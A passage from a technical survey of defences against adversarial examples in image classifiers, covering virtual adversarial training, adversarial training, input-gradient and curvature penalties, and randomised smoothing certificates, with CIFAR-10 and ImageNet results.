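VAT's search can also miss nearby errors for the same reason that gradient masking defeats an attack. For two classes, H contains the same factor p(1 − p) as the noise penalty for cross-entropy, so H shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If both scores of the two-pixel classifier are multiplied by 1,000, as in the earlier masking example, H rounds to zero and the search finds no direction.

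On CIFAR-10, networks trained with VAT classified clean pictures most accurately when the training perturbations were so large that Miyato and colleagues described the altered pictures as "on the verge of total corruption". Accuracy fell at still larger perturbation radii, which they attribute to needless smoothing over unnatural pictures. A radius that suits clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which changes people would overlook.

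With VAT, Miyato and colleagues wanted to make predictions equally smooth in every direction around each picture, and they concentrated on the most sensitive direction as the most efficient way to do this. On MNIST, they measured distance in ordinary pixel space. On CIFAR-10, they first whitened the photographs, using a linear transformation that gives every independent pattern of variation in the data the same variance. A step of fixed length in the whitened space changes patterns that vary a lot between photographs, such as broad areas of light and dark, more than it changes fine detail. A ball in the whitened space is therefore stretched in pixel space, but the stretching comes from the statistics of the data, not from human judgements of similarity.

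### Adversarial training as a penalty on the largest singular value

VAT uses the network's own prediction as its reference point, while adversarial training uses the correct label. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) showed that a version of adversarial training also amounts to power iteration, but on the Jacobian J of the scores.

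Suppose we use PGD to find the perturbation of length ε that causes the largest change in the scores, measured in Euclidean length. If the network is linear throughout the ball, a perturbation εv changes the scores by εJv, and backpropagating from that change gives a gradient in the direction JᵀJv. If PGD then takes a very large step, the projection back onto the ball keeps only this new direction. Each step therefore replaces v with a rescaled JᵀJv, which is power iteration on the matrix JᵀJ. The search converges to the direction that J stretches most, and the stretching factor is J's largest singular value, σ₁. Training against the attack adds a penalty proportional to ε · σ₁.

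The theorem of Roth and colleagues also covers other combinations of norms, but it holds only when the ball fits within a single linear piece of the network, the step size tends to infinity, and the attack maximises the change in the scores. Ordinary adversarial training uses cross-entropy instead, and its first-order effect is to penalise the input gradient.

To test whether the equivalence holds approximately in practice, Roth and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in four ways. They chose the strength of each penalty so that clean accuracy would fall about as much as under adversarial training.

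| Training of a seven-layer network | Clean accuracy | Effect on robustness to PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.5% | baseline |
| Adversarial, L2 | 83.6% | large gain |
| Penalty on σ₁ at each training picture | 84.6% | same gain as adversarial training |
| Penalty on each layer's largest singular value | 81.5% | little gain |

The adversarially trained network and the network with the σ₁ penalty were nearly equally robust across the whole range of attack sizes. The same was true for a larger network. Both methods kept the network close to linear out to the radius used in training, which helps explain why the equivalence holds outside the theorem's conditions. Adversarial perturbations aligned closely with the directions that the Jacobian stretches most.

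The layer-by-layer penalty, which descends from one Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013, lowered clean accuracy by twelve percentage points and hardly changed the Jacobian's singular values at test images. Roth and colleagues point out that it limits the slope everywhere in pixel space, including regions with no images. An ideal classifier might be flat around every image and change steeply in the empty space between classes, and a global penalty would penalize those harmless slopes.

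Their attack took only ten steps, although they report the same conclusions with more steps. They expected a Frobenius penalty to protect less well than a penalty on σ₁, because it limits the largest singular value only indirectly, but they did not test this. With ten classes, the squared Frobenius norm is at most ten times σ₁², so the two penalties are much closer to each other than noise training is to VAT at equal weight and radius.

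### VAT's penalty with a stronger search

Later methods kept VAT's divergence but replaced its single power iteration with a full adversarial attack. The best known, TRADES, adds the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions to the ordinary loss and uses many gradient steps to find the perturbation.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* tested such a method using the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 training pictures and 500,000 unlabelled ones from a larger collection. It measured accuracy under a PGD attack with an L-infinity radius of 8/255. TRADES reached 55.4% without the extra pictures, and the strengthened version of VAT reached 56.5% with them. A simpler approach reached 62.5%. It used an ordinary classifier to guess a label for each extra picture, then treated the guesses as correct during adversarial training. One explanation offered in the paper is that the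 guesses were mostly right and gave a more direct signal than the network's own changing predictions. VAT therefore benefited from not needing labels, but training on guessed labels made better use of the unlabelled pictures than comparing a network with itself.

Zhang and colleagues included TRADES in *PRBench*, their benchmark of robustness to random noise. The table adds TRADES and a stronger level of noise to the earlier CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18. The last two columns give the share of correctly classified pictures that stay correct under uniform random noise, at about the strength used in training and at four times that strength.

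| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Stable under noise of 0.03 | Stable under noise of 0.12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% |

In the last two columns, PGD training's lead over noise training grows with the noise, but these columns leave out pictures that a network gets wrong to begin with. If those count as errors, the noise-trained network was right about 93% of the time at a noise level of 0.03, compared with 83% or 84% for the PGD-trained one. At 0.12, the noise-trained network was right about 66% of the time and the PGD-trained one about 80%. Noise training remains the better choice for someone who expects only weak random noise.

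Zhang and colleagues also tested a compromise that draws several random perturbations for each picture and concentrates training on those with the highest loss. This took twice as long as PGD training. The resulting network classified 33.45% of pictures correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, apparently a substantial improvement over plain noise training, but 0.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Even the highest-loss direction among a few random ones is nearly perpendicular to the direction an attacker would choose.

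## Penalising the input gradient, from theory to ImageNet

PGD training searches for a harmful perturbation at every step, which makes training several times slower. Because the loss is a single number, its gradient at a picture gives, to first order, the most damaging direction, and the size of the gradient gives the damage. Training could therefore skip the search and keep the gradient small on clean pictures instead, which is faster. For years this method worked much less well than adversarial training, but in 2024 it came close on ImageNet.

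### Double backpropagation

The method is older than the discovery of adversarial examples. In 1991 Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun added a penalty on the input gradient to the training loss, hoping that a network less sensitive to small changes in its input would do better on unseen data. They called the method double backpropagation, because each training step differentiates twice:

1. Run the network on a picture x and compute the loss L.
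2. Backpropagate to the pixels to get the input gradient g.
3. Add (λ/2) · ‖g‖² to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, which means backpropagating through the calculation of g as well.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) revived the penalty as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers sometimes interpret a prediction by displaying the input gradient as a map of the pixels that mattered to it. The hypothesis behind the work, stated in the thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), is that a network whose gradients are smooth, with few extreme values, should be harder to fool and easier to interpret.

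Their main evidence came from transferred attacks. Across several architectures and datasets, networks trained with the penalty resisted adversarial examples made for other networks. Examples made for the penalised networks fooled the other networks as effectively as examples made for those networks, and people found the resulting mistakes more reasonable. But perturbations often transfer weakly between ordinary networks, so resistance to transferred examples is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who can compute the defended network's own gradient.

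### From an attack to a penalty

The dual-norm rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues links the penalty to adversarial training. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by g · δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If δ has Lp norm ε, Hölder's inequality limits this change to ε times the Lq norm of g, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The best one-step attack reaches this limit.

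Now train on an even mix of clean and attacked pictures. The loss for each picture is

½ L(x) + ½ L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2) · ‖g‖*

where ‖g‖* is the dual norm. In the two-pixel classifier, with ε = 0.05, the penalised loss on the right is 0.677, and the exact average on the left is 0.685. To first order, then, a penalty on the dual norm is the same as training against a one-step attack.

The penalty therefore already targets the worst direction in its ball. If it fails, the reason must be something other than averaging over directions, such as the error in the first-order estimate of the loss or the choice of ball.

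To test the approximation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step attacks and seven-step PGD, varying the strength of each. All the methods gave about the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability. Penalties on the L1 and L2 norms were interchangeable after rescaling, because the two norms stayed almost exactly proportional. However, the test perturbations changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255, so the result doesn't show that the methods would still agree at the conventional radius of 8/255.

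### How the gradient grows with the number of pixels

The same paper examines the size of the gradient before training. Networks start with random weights, and the usual method makes the variance of each weight inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit. This keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer.

Consider a single unit connected to all d pixels. Its weights have a typical size of 1/√d. An FGSM step of size ε adds up d contributions of about ε/√d each, so it moves the output by about

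ε · √d

Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth proportional to d because they held the average weight fixed as pixels were added. With the correction, an attacker has about seven times as much leverage on an ImageNet picture as on a CIFAR-10 picture, instead of 49 times.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that deep networks of fully connected and convolutional layers behave in the same way at initialisation. Adding or widening layers creates more paths from each pixel to the output, but the initialisation recipe makes the weights smaller to match. The two effects cancel, so the architecture hardly matters. The proof assumes ReLU activations, which keep positive values and replace negative values with zero. It doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet, in which some signals skip layers.

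Trained networks no longer have independent random weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. To test whether the pattern survives training, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained networks with similar structures and the same number of weights at each size. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew like √d, and vulnerability grew with it, while clean accuracy was the same at every size. Stronger PGD training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, at first with almost no loss of accuracy.

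This may explain why Tanay and Griffin saw no such growth when they enlarged MNIST digits, since training a linear SVM already keeps its weights small.

In the same paper, the measured gradients shrank on the training pictures as training went on but grew on the test pictures. A network can thus satisfy a gradient penalty on its training pictures and still be steep around new ones.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a stronger result about untrained convolutional networks with one output, whose sign decides between two classes. With probability at least 95% over the random weights, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the sign. The bound doesn't grow with the input dimension d, while the length of a typical picture grows like √d, so the step is about 1/√d times as long as the picture, up to a constant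 that depends on the architecture. No attack could do much better in general, since even a random linear classifier requires a step of that order.

The proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- the output at the picture is no larger than some constant a;
- the gradient there has length at least C;
- the gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C.

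The slope along the gradient is then at least 2C/3 throughout that distance. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The proof also extends this from a continuous path to a single step. Large random networks are thus vulnerable because they are nearly linear over the distance an attacker needs to cover.

The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow too much from one layer to the next, and an activation function with a continuous second derivative. This excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for it. The theorem does not cover trained networks.

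### Why a small gradient was not enough

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, observe that gradient penalties had not been competitive with multi-step adversarial training up to that point. They derived a condition that helps explain why. Suppose that the classifier can make a mistake only if the loss reaches some threshold ℓ₀. Then no perturbation of size ε can succeed as long as

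ε · ‖g‖* + ω(ε) < ℓ₀ − L(x)

Here ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the true loss exceeds its linear estimate within distance ε. A robust network needs a small gradient, a small ω and a loss well below the threshold, but a gradient penalty acts directly only on the gradient.

The penalty can therefore fall without any gain in robustness, and training may even encourage gradient masking. Multiplying both scores of the two-pixel classifier by 50 makes it no harder to fool, but the L1 norm of the loss gradient falls from 3.15 to 0.016. The loss falls too, so minimising the sum of the loss and the penalty would favour this change on every picture the network classifies correctly.

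Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, attacked a standard ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. After ten steps of PGD, the model still classified only 0.25% of them correctly. The gradient's L1 norm averaged 0.030 on images where the attack failed and 3,021 on those where it succeeded. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0.00%, so the small gradients had probably kept PGD from finding nearby adversarial examples.

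Another difficulty is that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. The gradient at an image carries no information about a kink just beyond it, where the loss may start to increase.

Training also has difficulty moving the kinks. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses a penalty on the gradient of a ReLU network's score. That gradient depends on the weights and on which units are switched on. A tiny change in a bias, the constant added to a unit's input, almost never switches a unit on or off, so the penalty gives the biases no training signal. A penalty on the gradient of the loss does give them some signal, through the softmax probabilities, but it still does not measure how close a kink is.

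The input gradient carries more information when the activation function is smooth, because a unit that is about to switch on already affects it. At an input of −1, ReLU has a slope of exactly zero. Softplus, which computes log(1 + eᶻ) for an input z, has a slope of 0.27 there, and its slope changes continuously with z.

### Penalties on curvature and on departures from a straight line

One way to control the loss farther from the input is to penalise its curvature as well as its slope. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) begins by comparing a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 before and after adversarial training. The original network was 38.0% accurate under FGSM at 4/255 but only 0.2% accurate under 20-step PGD. After some further training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. PGD's extra steps now gave the attacker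 little advantage over FGSM, because the gradient changed little along the way. Direct measurements confirmed that the curvature of the loss had fallen sharply.

They then calculated how far away the nearest error must be if the loss is quadratic near the picture. Let c be the rise in the loss that causes an error, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The L2 distance is at least

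(‖g‖ / ν) · (√(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1)

With c = 1, ‖g‖ = 1 and almost no curvature, this distance is 1. Raising ν to 100 reduces it to 0.132, and then setting the gradient to zero increases it only to 0.141. Shrinking the gradient therefore has little effect on the distance when the loss is strongly curved.

Their method, CURE, penalises this curvature. The first version they considered was isotropic. It would have penalised the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z, which equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. Only a few eigenvalues are large in practice, so a random direction mostly misses them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore chose directions of high curvature, using the gradient as a guide, and estimated Hz from the difference between the gradients at two points:

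Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

The step h also matters for ReLU networks. Their scores have no curvature within a linear piece, but comparing two separate points can reveal the kinks between them.

Under a 20-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 36.3% accuracy when trained with CURE, 43.7% with adversarial training and 0.0% with ordinary training. A larger network reached 41.4%, 45.8% and 0.0%, respectively.

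Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, went after the error of the linear estimate itself. They defined

γ = the maximum over δ in the ball of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ |

The loss at any point x + δ in the ball can differ from L(x) by at most |g · δ| + γ. The local linearity regulariser (LLR) finds the δ where the linear estimate is least accurate and penalises both terms there. This still requires an inner search, but a shorter one than in adversarial training.

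They also used γ to show how adversarial training fails when the attack uses too few steps. Networks trained against one or two steps of PGD had values of γ around 10, compared with around 0.1 for four or more steps. The networks trained against the weaker attacks had become highly curved near the training images, which defeats a short attack without removing the nearby errors.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for four versions of the same wide residual network, all with softplus in place of ReLU. The weaker attack is a 20-step gradient attack, and the strongest one targets every wrong class in turn.

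| Training | Clean accuracy | Weaker attack | Strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training is the most accurate under the weaker attack but loses eight points under the strongest one, while LLR loses three and ends up more accurate. On ImageNet, LLR reached 47% accuracy against perturbations of size 4/255 with a much larger network, ResNet-152, and trained five times as fast as adversarial training. Qin and colleagues evaluated that network on 1,000 test images, before AutoAttack existed.

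Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether the added linearity of robust networks causes their resistance. CURE and LLR are evidence that it helps, since both penalise departures from linearity directly and make networks more robust. Linearity protects a network only if the input gradient is also small, because a steep linear function is easy to exploit.

### Finite differences in place of double backpropagation

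Finlay and Oberman wanted a gradient penalty that was cheap enough for ImageNet. Double backpropagation scaled poorly to large networks, so they estimated the slope by taking a short step along the gradient and measuring how much the loss changed:

‖g‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + h·u) − L(x)) / h)²

Here u is the gradient scaled to length 1, and h was 0.01. Training treats u as fixed, so two ordinary rounds of backpropagation are enough. For protection against L-infinity attacks, u comes from the signs of the gradient instead, which gives an estimate of the gradient's L1 norm. Because the step is finite, the estimate is larger than the true slope if the loss curves upwards within a distance of h, so the penalty also discourages some curvature.

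They tested 1,000 pictures with PGD and three other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and counted the closest error that any attack found. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ReLU network, converted from error rates:

| Training | Clean accuracy | At 2/255 | At 8/255 | Hours of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, radius 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
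| Adversarial, radius 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Squared L1 gradient penalty | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

The penalty almost matches adversarial training at 2/255 and takes half the time. Finlay and Oberman put its overall deficit at about 5%, but at 8/255 the penalty is nearly 13 points behind the network trained for that radius. The step h may be part of the reason. A perturbation that changes every pixel by 8/255 has length 1.74, so a step of length 0.01 tests the loss over only a tiny part of that distance.

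On ImageNet, an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. A squared L2 penalty on the input gradient raised accuracy under adversarial perturbations of size 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%, and increased training time on four GPUs from 20 hours to 34. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 4.1%. The experiments did not include an adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison because training one would have taken too long.

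### Near-parity on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the simplest version of the method. They penalised the L1 norm of the loss gradient at clean images, computed it by double backpropagation, and added no perturbed images, curvature term or inner search. Their main change was to use Swin-B, a mid-sized vision transformer that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. Like most transformers, it has smooth activation functions.

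The training loss gave the ordinary loss a weight of 0.8 and the gradient penalty a weight of 1.2. Relative to the ordinary loss, the penalty therefore counted 1.5 times as much as it would in a first-order estimate of the loss under attack at 4/255. Both the penalised network and the adversarially trained network used for comparison started from a network pretrained on ordinary images. The adversarial training used three-step PGD perturbations, following the recipe behind the best ImageNet results at the time.

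| Training of Swin-B | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Passes through the network per batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2 |
| L1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 5 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 8 |

At a perturbation radius of 4/255, the penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the computing time, with slightly better clean accuracy. At 1/255, their robust accuracies differ by less than half a point, although adversarial training at a smaller radius might have done better there. A heavier penalty narrowed the gap at 4/255 to 3.64 points but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

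Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran 100-step PGD at radii up to 32/255. The accuracy gap between the two networks widened with the radius but stayed below ten points. Both accuracies fell smoothly towards zero, as they should when an attacker can change the image almost arbitrarily.

To find out why the penalty had done so much worse before, the researchers copied a trained ResNet-50 and replaced every ReLU in the copies with GELU or SiLU, two similar but smooth functions. After briefly retraining the copies to recover from the swap, they trained each version for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training.

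| Activation function | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack at 4/255 | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack at 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the gradient penalty but only one point under adversarial training. The ReLU network's clean accuracy also collapsed, so the problem was that it could not learn to classify under a penalty this strong, not gradient masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to ReLU's kinks, since gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce a penalty that is not differentiable.

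The comparison doesn't prove that a gradient penalty is useless with ReLU, since Finlay and Oberman's ReLU network gained a good deal of robustness, though with a different penalty and on smaller images. Even smooth networks collapsed in the same way unless they were trained with an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, such as Adam, and a very low initial learning rate. Some earlier failures may therefore have come from the training setup.

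A network trained to have small gradients may only appear robust because of gradient masking, so the paper reports several checks. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Doubling the number of steps in the other attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. Perturbations made for the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, while 100-step PGD on the penalised network's own gradients lowered accuracy to 54%. If those gradients were masked, the transferred perturbations would often do more damage. The checks are not a guarantee, but they make large hidden errors within 4/255 seem unlikely.

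A CIFAR-10 test at 8/255 gave similar results. A small residual network reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training, while the penalty gave eight points higher clean accuracy. But the adversarially trained baseline was weak. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues beat both networks on clean accuracy and on accuracy under AutoAttack.

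The ImageNet result contradicts the common belief that penalising the gradient on clean images is a far weaker defence than adversarial training. Much of the penalty's earlier shortfall apparently came from the activation function and the optimizer. The result doesn't support isotropic smoothing, because the penalty is effective due to its use of the gradient's L1 norm, which measures the damage from the worst L-infinity perturbation. Like the L-infinity ball, the penalty treats all pixels alike. It also lowers clean accuracy by more than six points, about as much as adversarial training does.

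### What still separates the penalty from adversarial training

On clean images, the two robust Swin-B networks had almost the same average gradient norm and curvature. The average L2 norm of the gradient was 28.7 in the ordinary network and 0.31 in both robust ones. The average curvature, measured by the size of the largest eigenvalue of H, fell from about a million in the ordinary network to 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. Penalising the gradient alone therefore removed nearly all the curvature that CURE and LLR target directly.

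The networks differ a short distance from the clean pictures. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss along the path from each clean picture to its attacked version. The adversarially trained network had a higher loss than the penalised network near the clean picture, but a lower one farther out. The penalised network's gradient and curvature rose faster along the path, and its average departure from linearity within the ball was about twice as large. The researchers suggest that the penalised network overfits to the clean pictures, meaning that it is flattest where the penalty acts. This explanation fits the widening gap at larger radii.

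Moving the penalty away from the clean images should then help. Penalising the gradient at images with added Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy slightly, from 51.66% to 52.04%. Penalising it at PGD examples, starting from the adversarially trained network, gave 56.49%, just above the 56.12% from adversarial training alone. This second method requires searching for adversarial examples, which the penalty was meant to avoid.

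To first order, FGSM training is the same as penalising the input gradient. A Swin-B trained with FGSM kept up with the penalised network for about 40 epochs but then collapsed, while the penalised network never did. At epoch 57, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy was 52% under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. FGSM training uses the loss at a single point on the edge of the perturbation ball, and a network can keep the loss low there while it rises elsewhere. The gradient penalty gives the network no such point to exploit, although it depends on the loss being smooth near the image.

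### Gradients that follow the edges in a picture

Robust networks also differ from ordinary ones in where their gradients are large. In the ordinary Swin-B, the gradient tends to be largest in flat areas of the image and looks like noise. In both robust versions, it follows the outlines of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between gradient size and edge strength at each point, both on a logarithmic scale, and found it was about −0.45 for the ordinary network and 0.56 for each of the robust ones.

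To test whether this pattern causes robustness or only accompanies it, they then trained a network to align the input gradient of a single class's score with a map of the picture's edges, without penalising the gradient's size. The class was usually one to which the network assigned a high probability. The edge map is the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical changes in brightness.

This network reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Its robust accuracy is more than 60% of that achieved by adversarial training, although its penalty has no term for perturbations or the length of the gradient. Unlike the other penalties, this one treats pixels differently depending on the image content.

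Two failed variants complicate the causal claim. Training did not converge when the gradient of the loss was aligned with the edges. Aligning only the magnitude of the class gradient produced maps that looked like the picture, but the gradient's sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels, and the network was not robust. Large gradients on edges are therefore not enough for robustness, because their signs also have to vary smoothly across the picture.

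*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) treats edge alignment as a special case of a broader method, which aligns the gradient with the image itself and does the same for the features in later layers. If the gradient points exactly along the image vector, a perturbation at right angles to it has no first-order effect on the loss. On CIFAR-10, small convolutional networks trained this way beat adversarial training by up to 15.2% under a version of PGD.

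The argument does not rule out attacks along the picture's own direction, where the slope may still be steep. Lin and colleagues reply that such changes mainly strengthen or weaken features already present. Their tests used only pictures that every compared network classified correctly, so the results leave out any loss of clean accuracy. The alignment was about 0.94 on training pictures but only around 0.5 on test pictures, so, as with the size of the gradient, good behaviour on the training pictures carried over only in part.

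### Other recent variants

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares adversarial training with a penalty on total variation, the overall amount by which the classifier's output changes across its inputs. Both made networks more robust and concentrated the gradient on fewer pixels. A measure of this concentration rose from 0.12 with ordinary training to 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with the penalty. Weight decay, which does not depend on the gradient, left it at 0.12.

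Other work tries to make the network flatter with even less computation. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* derives a small set of sensitive directions from the pattern of active ReLU units and penalises the network's response along them. On MNIST, removing each adversarial perturbation's component along these directions cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. The penalty takes about as much computation as 2.8 steps of PGD. It matches three-step adversarial training for perturbations up to 2% of the image's L2 norm, but adversarial training is better for larger ones. For a typical MNIST digit, 2% is an L2 distance of about 0.18, far smaller than the perturbations that fooled the networks of 2013 and 2014.

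Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that a large learning rate leads ordinary training, without any penalty, to solutions with less curvature in pixel space. Training with explicit curvature penalties took about four times as long in their experiments. They measured how stable the gradient maps were under attack but not how often the label stayed correct, so it remains open whether a large learning rate also improves robust accuracy.

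## Guaranteeing a stable prediction within a pixel-space radius

Networks trained with random noise still fail against adversarially chosen perturbations, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed that a classifier built from such a network can have a proven guarantee of robustness. The method, randomised smoothing, labels a picture by a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies. A theorem gives an L2 radius within which no perturbation can change the result of the vote. The network may still have adversarial examples very close to the picture, but they are too rare among the noisy copies to determine the label.

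### Why the worst case is a half-space

Suppose there are two classes, and let p be the share of noisy copies of x that the network assigns to the winning class. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s for each pixel. If an attacker moves the picture to x + δ, the noisy copies also move by δ. The vote changes if the network assigns at least half of the moved copies to the other class.

The theorem assumes nothing about the network except p, so it has to cover the least favourable arrangement of its errors. These errors take up a share 1 − p of the original cloud, and the least favourable arrangement gives them as large a share as possible of the moved one. At any point z, the moved cloud is denser than the original by the factor

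exp( (δ · (z − x) − ½‖δ‖²) / s² )

This factor depends only on how far z lies along δ, and it grows with that distance. The errors therefore do most damage if they fill everything beyond a plane perpendicular to δ. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, makes this step rigorous.)

The region beyond the plane contains a share 1 − p of the original cloud, so the plane lies at a distance of s · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. The vote changes only when the centre of the cloud reaches the plane, because half of the copies are then on the wrong side. The certified radius is therefore

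R = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

With more than two classes, p₁ for the winner and p₂ for the runner-up, it is (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Ford and colleagues' half-space formula has the same form, but it estimates the distance to the network's own nearest error and assumes a flat decision boundary. The certificate applies to the vote instead and holds for a boundary of any shape.

For a linear classifier, the certificate is exact. The two-pixel classifier with scores 3x₁ and 4x₂ labels the picture (0.6, 0.4) "cat", and the boundary is 0.04 away. With s = 0.05, the share of noisy copies labelled "cat" is Φ(0.8), or 78.8%, so the certified radius is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues describe a network that is wrong only inside a slab around the picture and right on both sides of it. For such a network, the vote can be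 correct everywhere in pixel space while the certified radius is close to zero.

No formula can guarantee a larger radius from p alone, because a network with a flat decision boundary at distance R would change its prediction just beyond it. The theorem covers exactly the perturbations in an L2 ball, so isotropic noise guarantees a stable prediction for small changes when size is measured the same way in every direction.

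### Estimating the vote by sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Label 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Label 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

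The second step needs new copies because the first hundred would favour the label they had just selected.

With noise s = 0.5 and a top-class probability p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 1.16, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the candidate label, the lower limit on p is about 0.989 and the radius shrinks to 1.15. Even if all the copies receive that label, the lower limit on p is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8 times s.

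Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. Prediction without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies per picture, and it was right 65% of the time and abstained 12% of the time. An attacker may still be able to force many abstentions with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, because the vote becomes close as the perturbation nears that length.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet test images. An image counts only if the vote is correct and the certified radius is at least the one shown.

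| Noise level s | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified at L2 radius 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit on the guaranteed radius, which is 0.95 for the weakest noise and 1.9 for the middle level. More noise makes larger radii possible, but raising it from 0.25 to 1.00 lowers clean accuracy by 23 percentage points.

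These L2 radii guarantee much less in L-infinity. An L-infinity ball is a cube whose corners lie √d times as far from the centre as its faces, and an L2 ball must reach those corners to cover it. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the L2 radius of 1.16 therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 1.16/388, or about 0.8/255, which is less than one 8-bit step.

Guaranteeing a stable prediction within the conventional ImageNet radius of 4/255 would require an L2 radius of 6.1. Even with s = 1, the network could mislabel at most about one noisy copy in 1.8 billion, and 100,000 samples can't establish such a low rate. With that many samples, s would have to be at least 1.6, which is more than the full range of a pixel value.

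### Training the network for the vote

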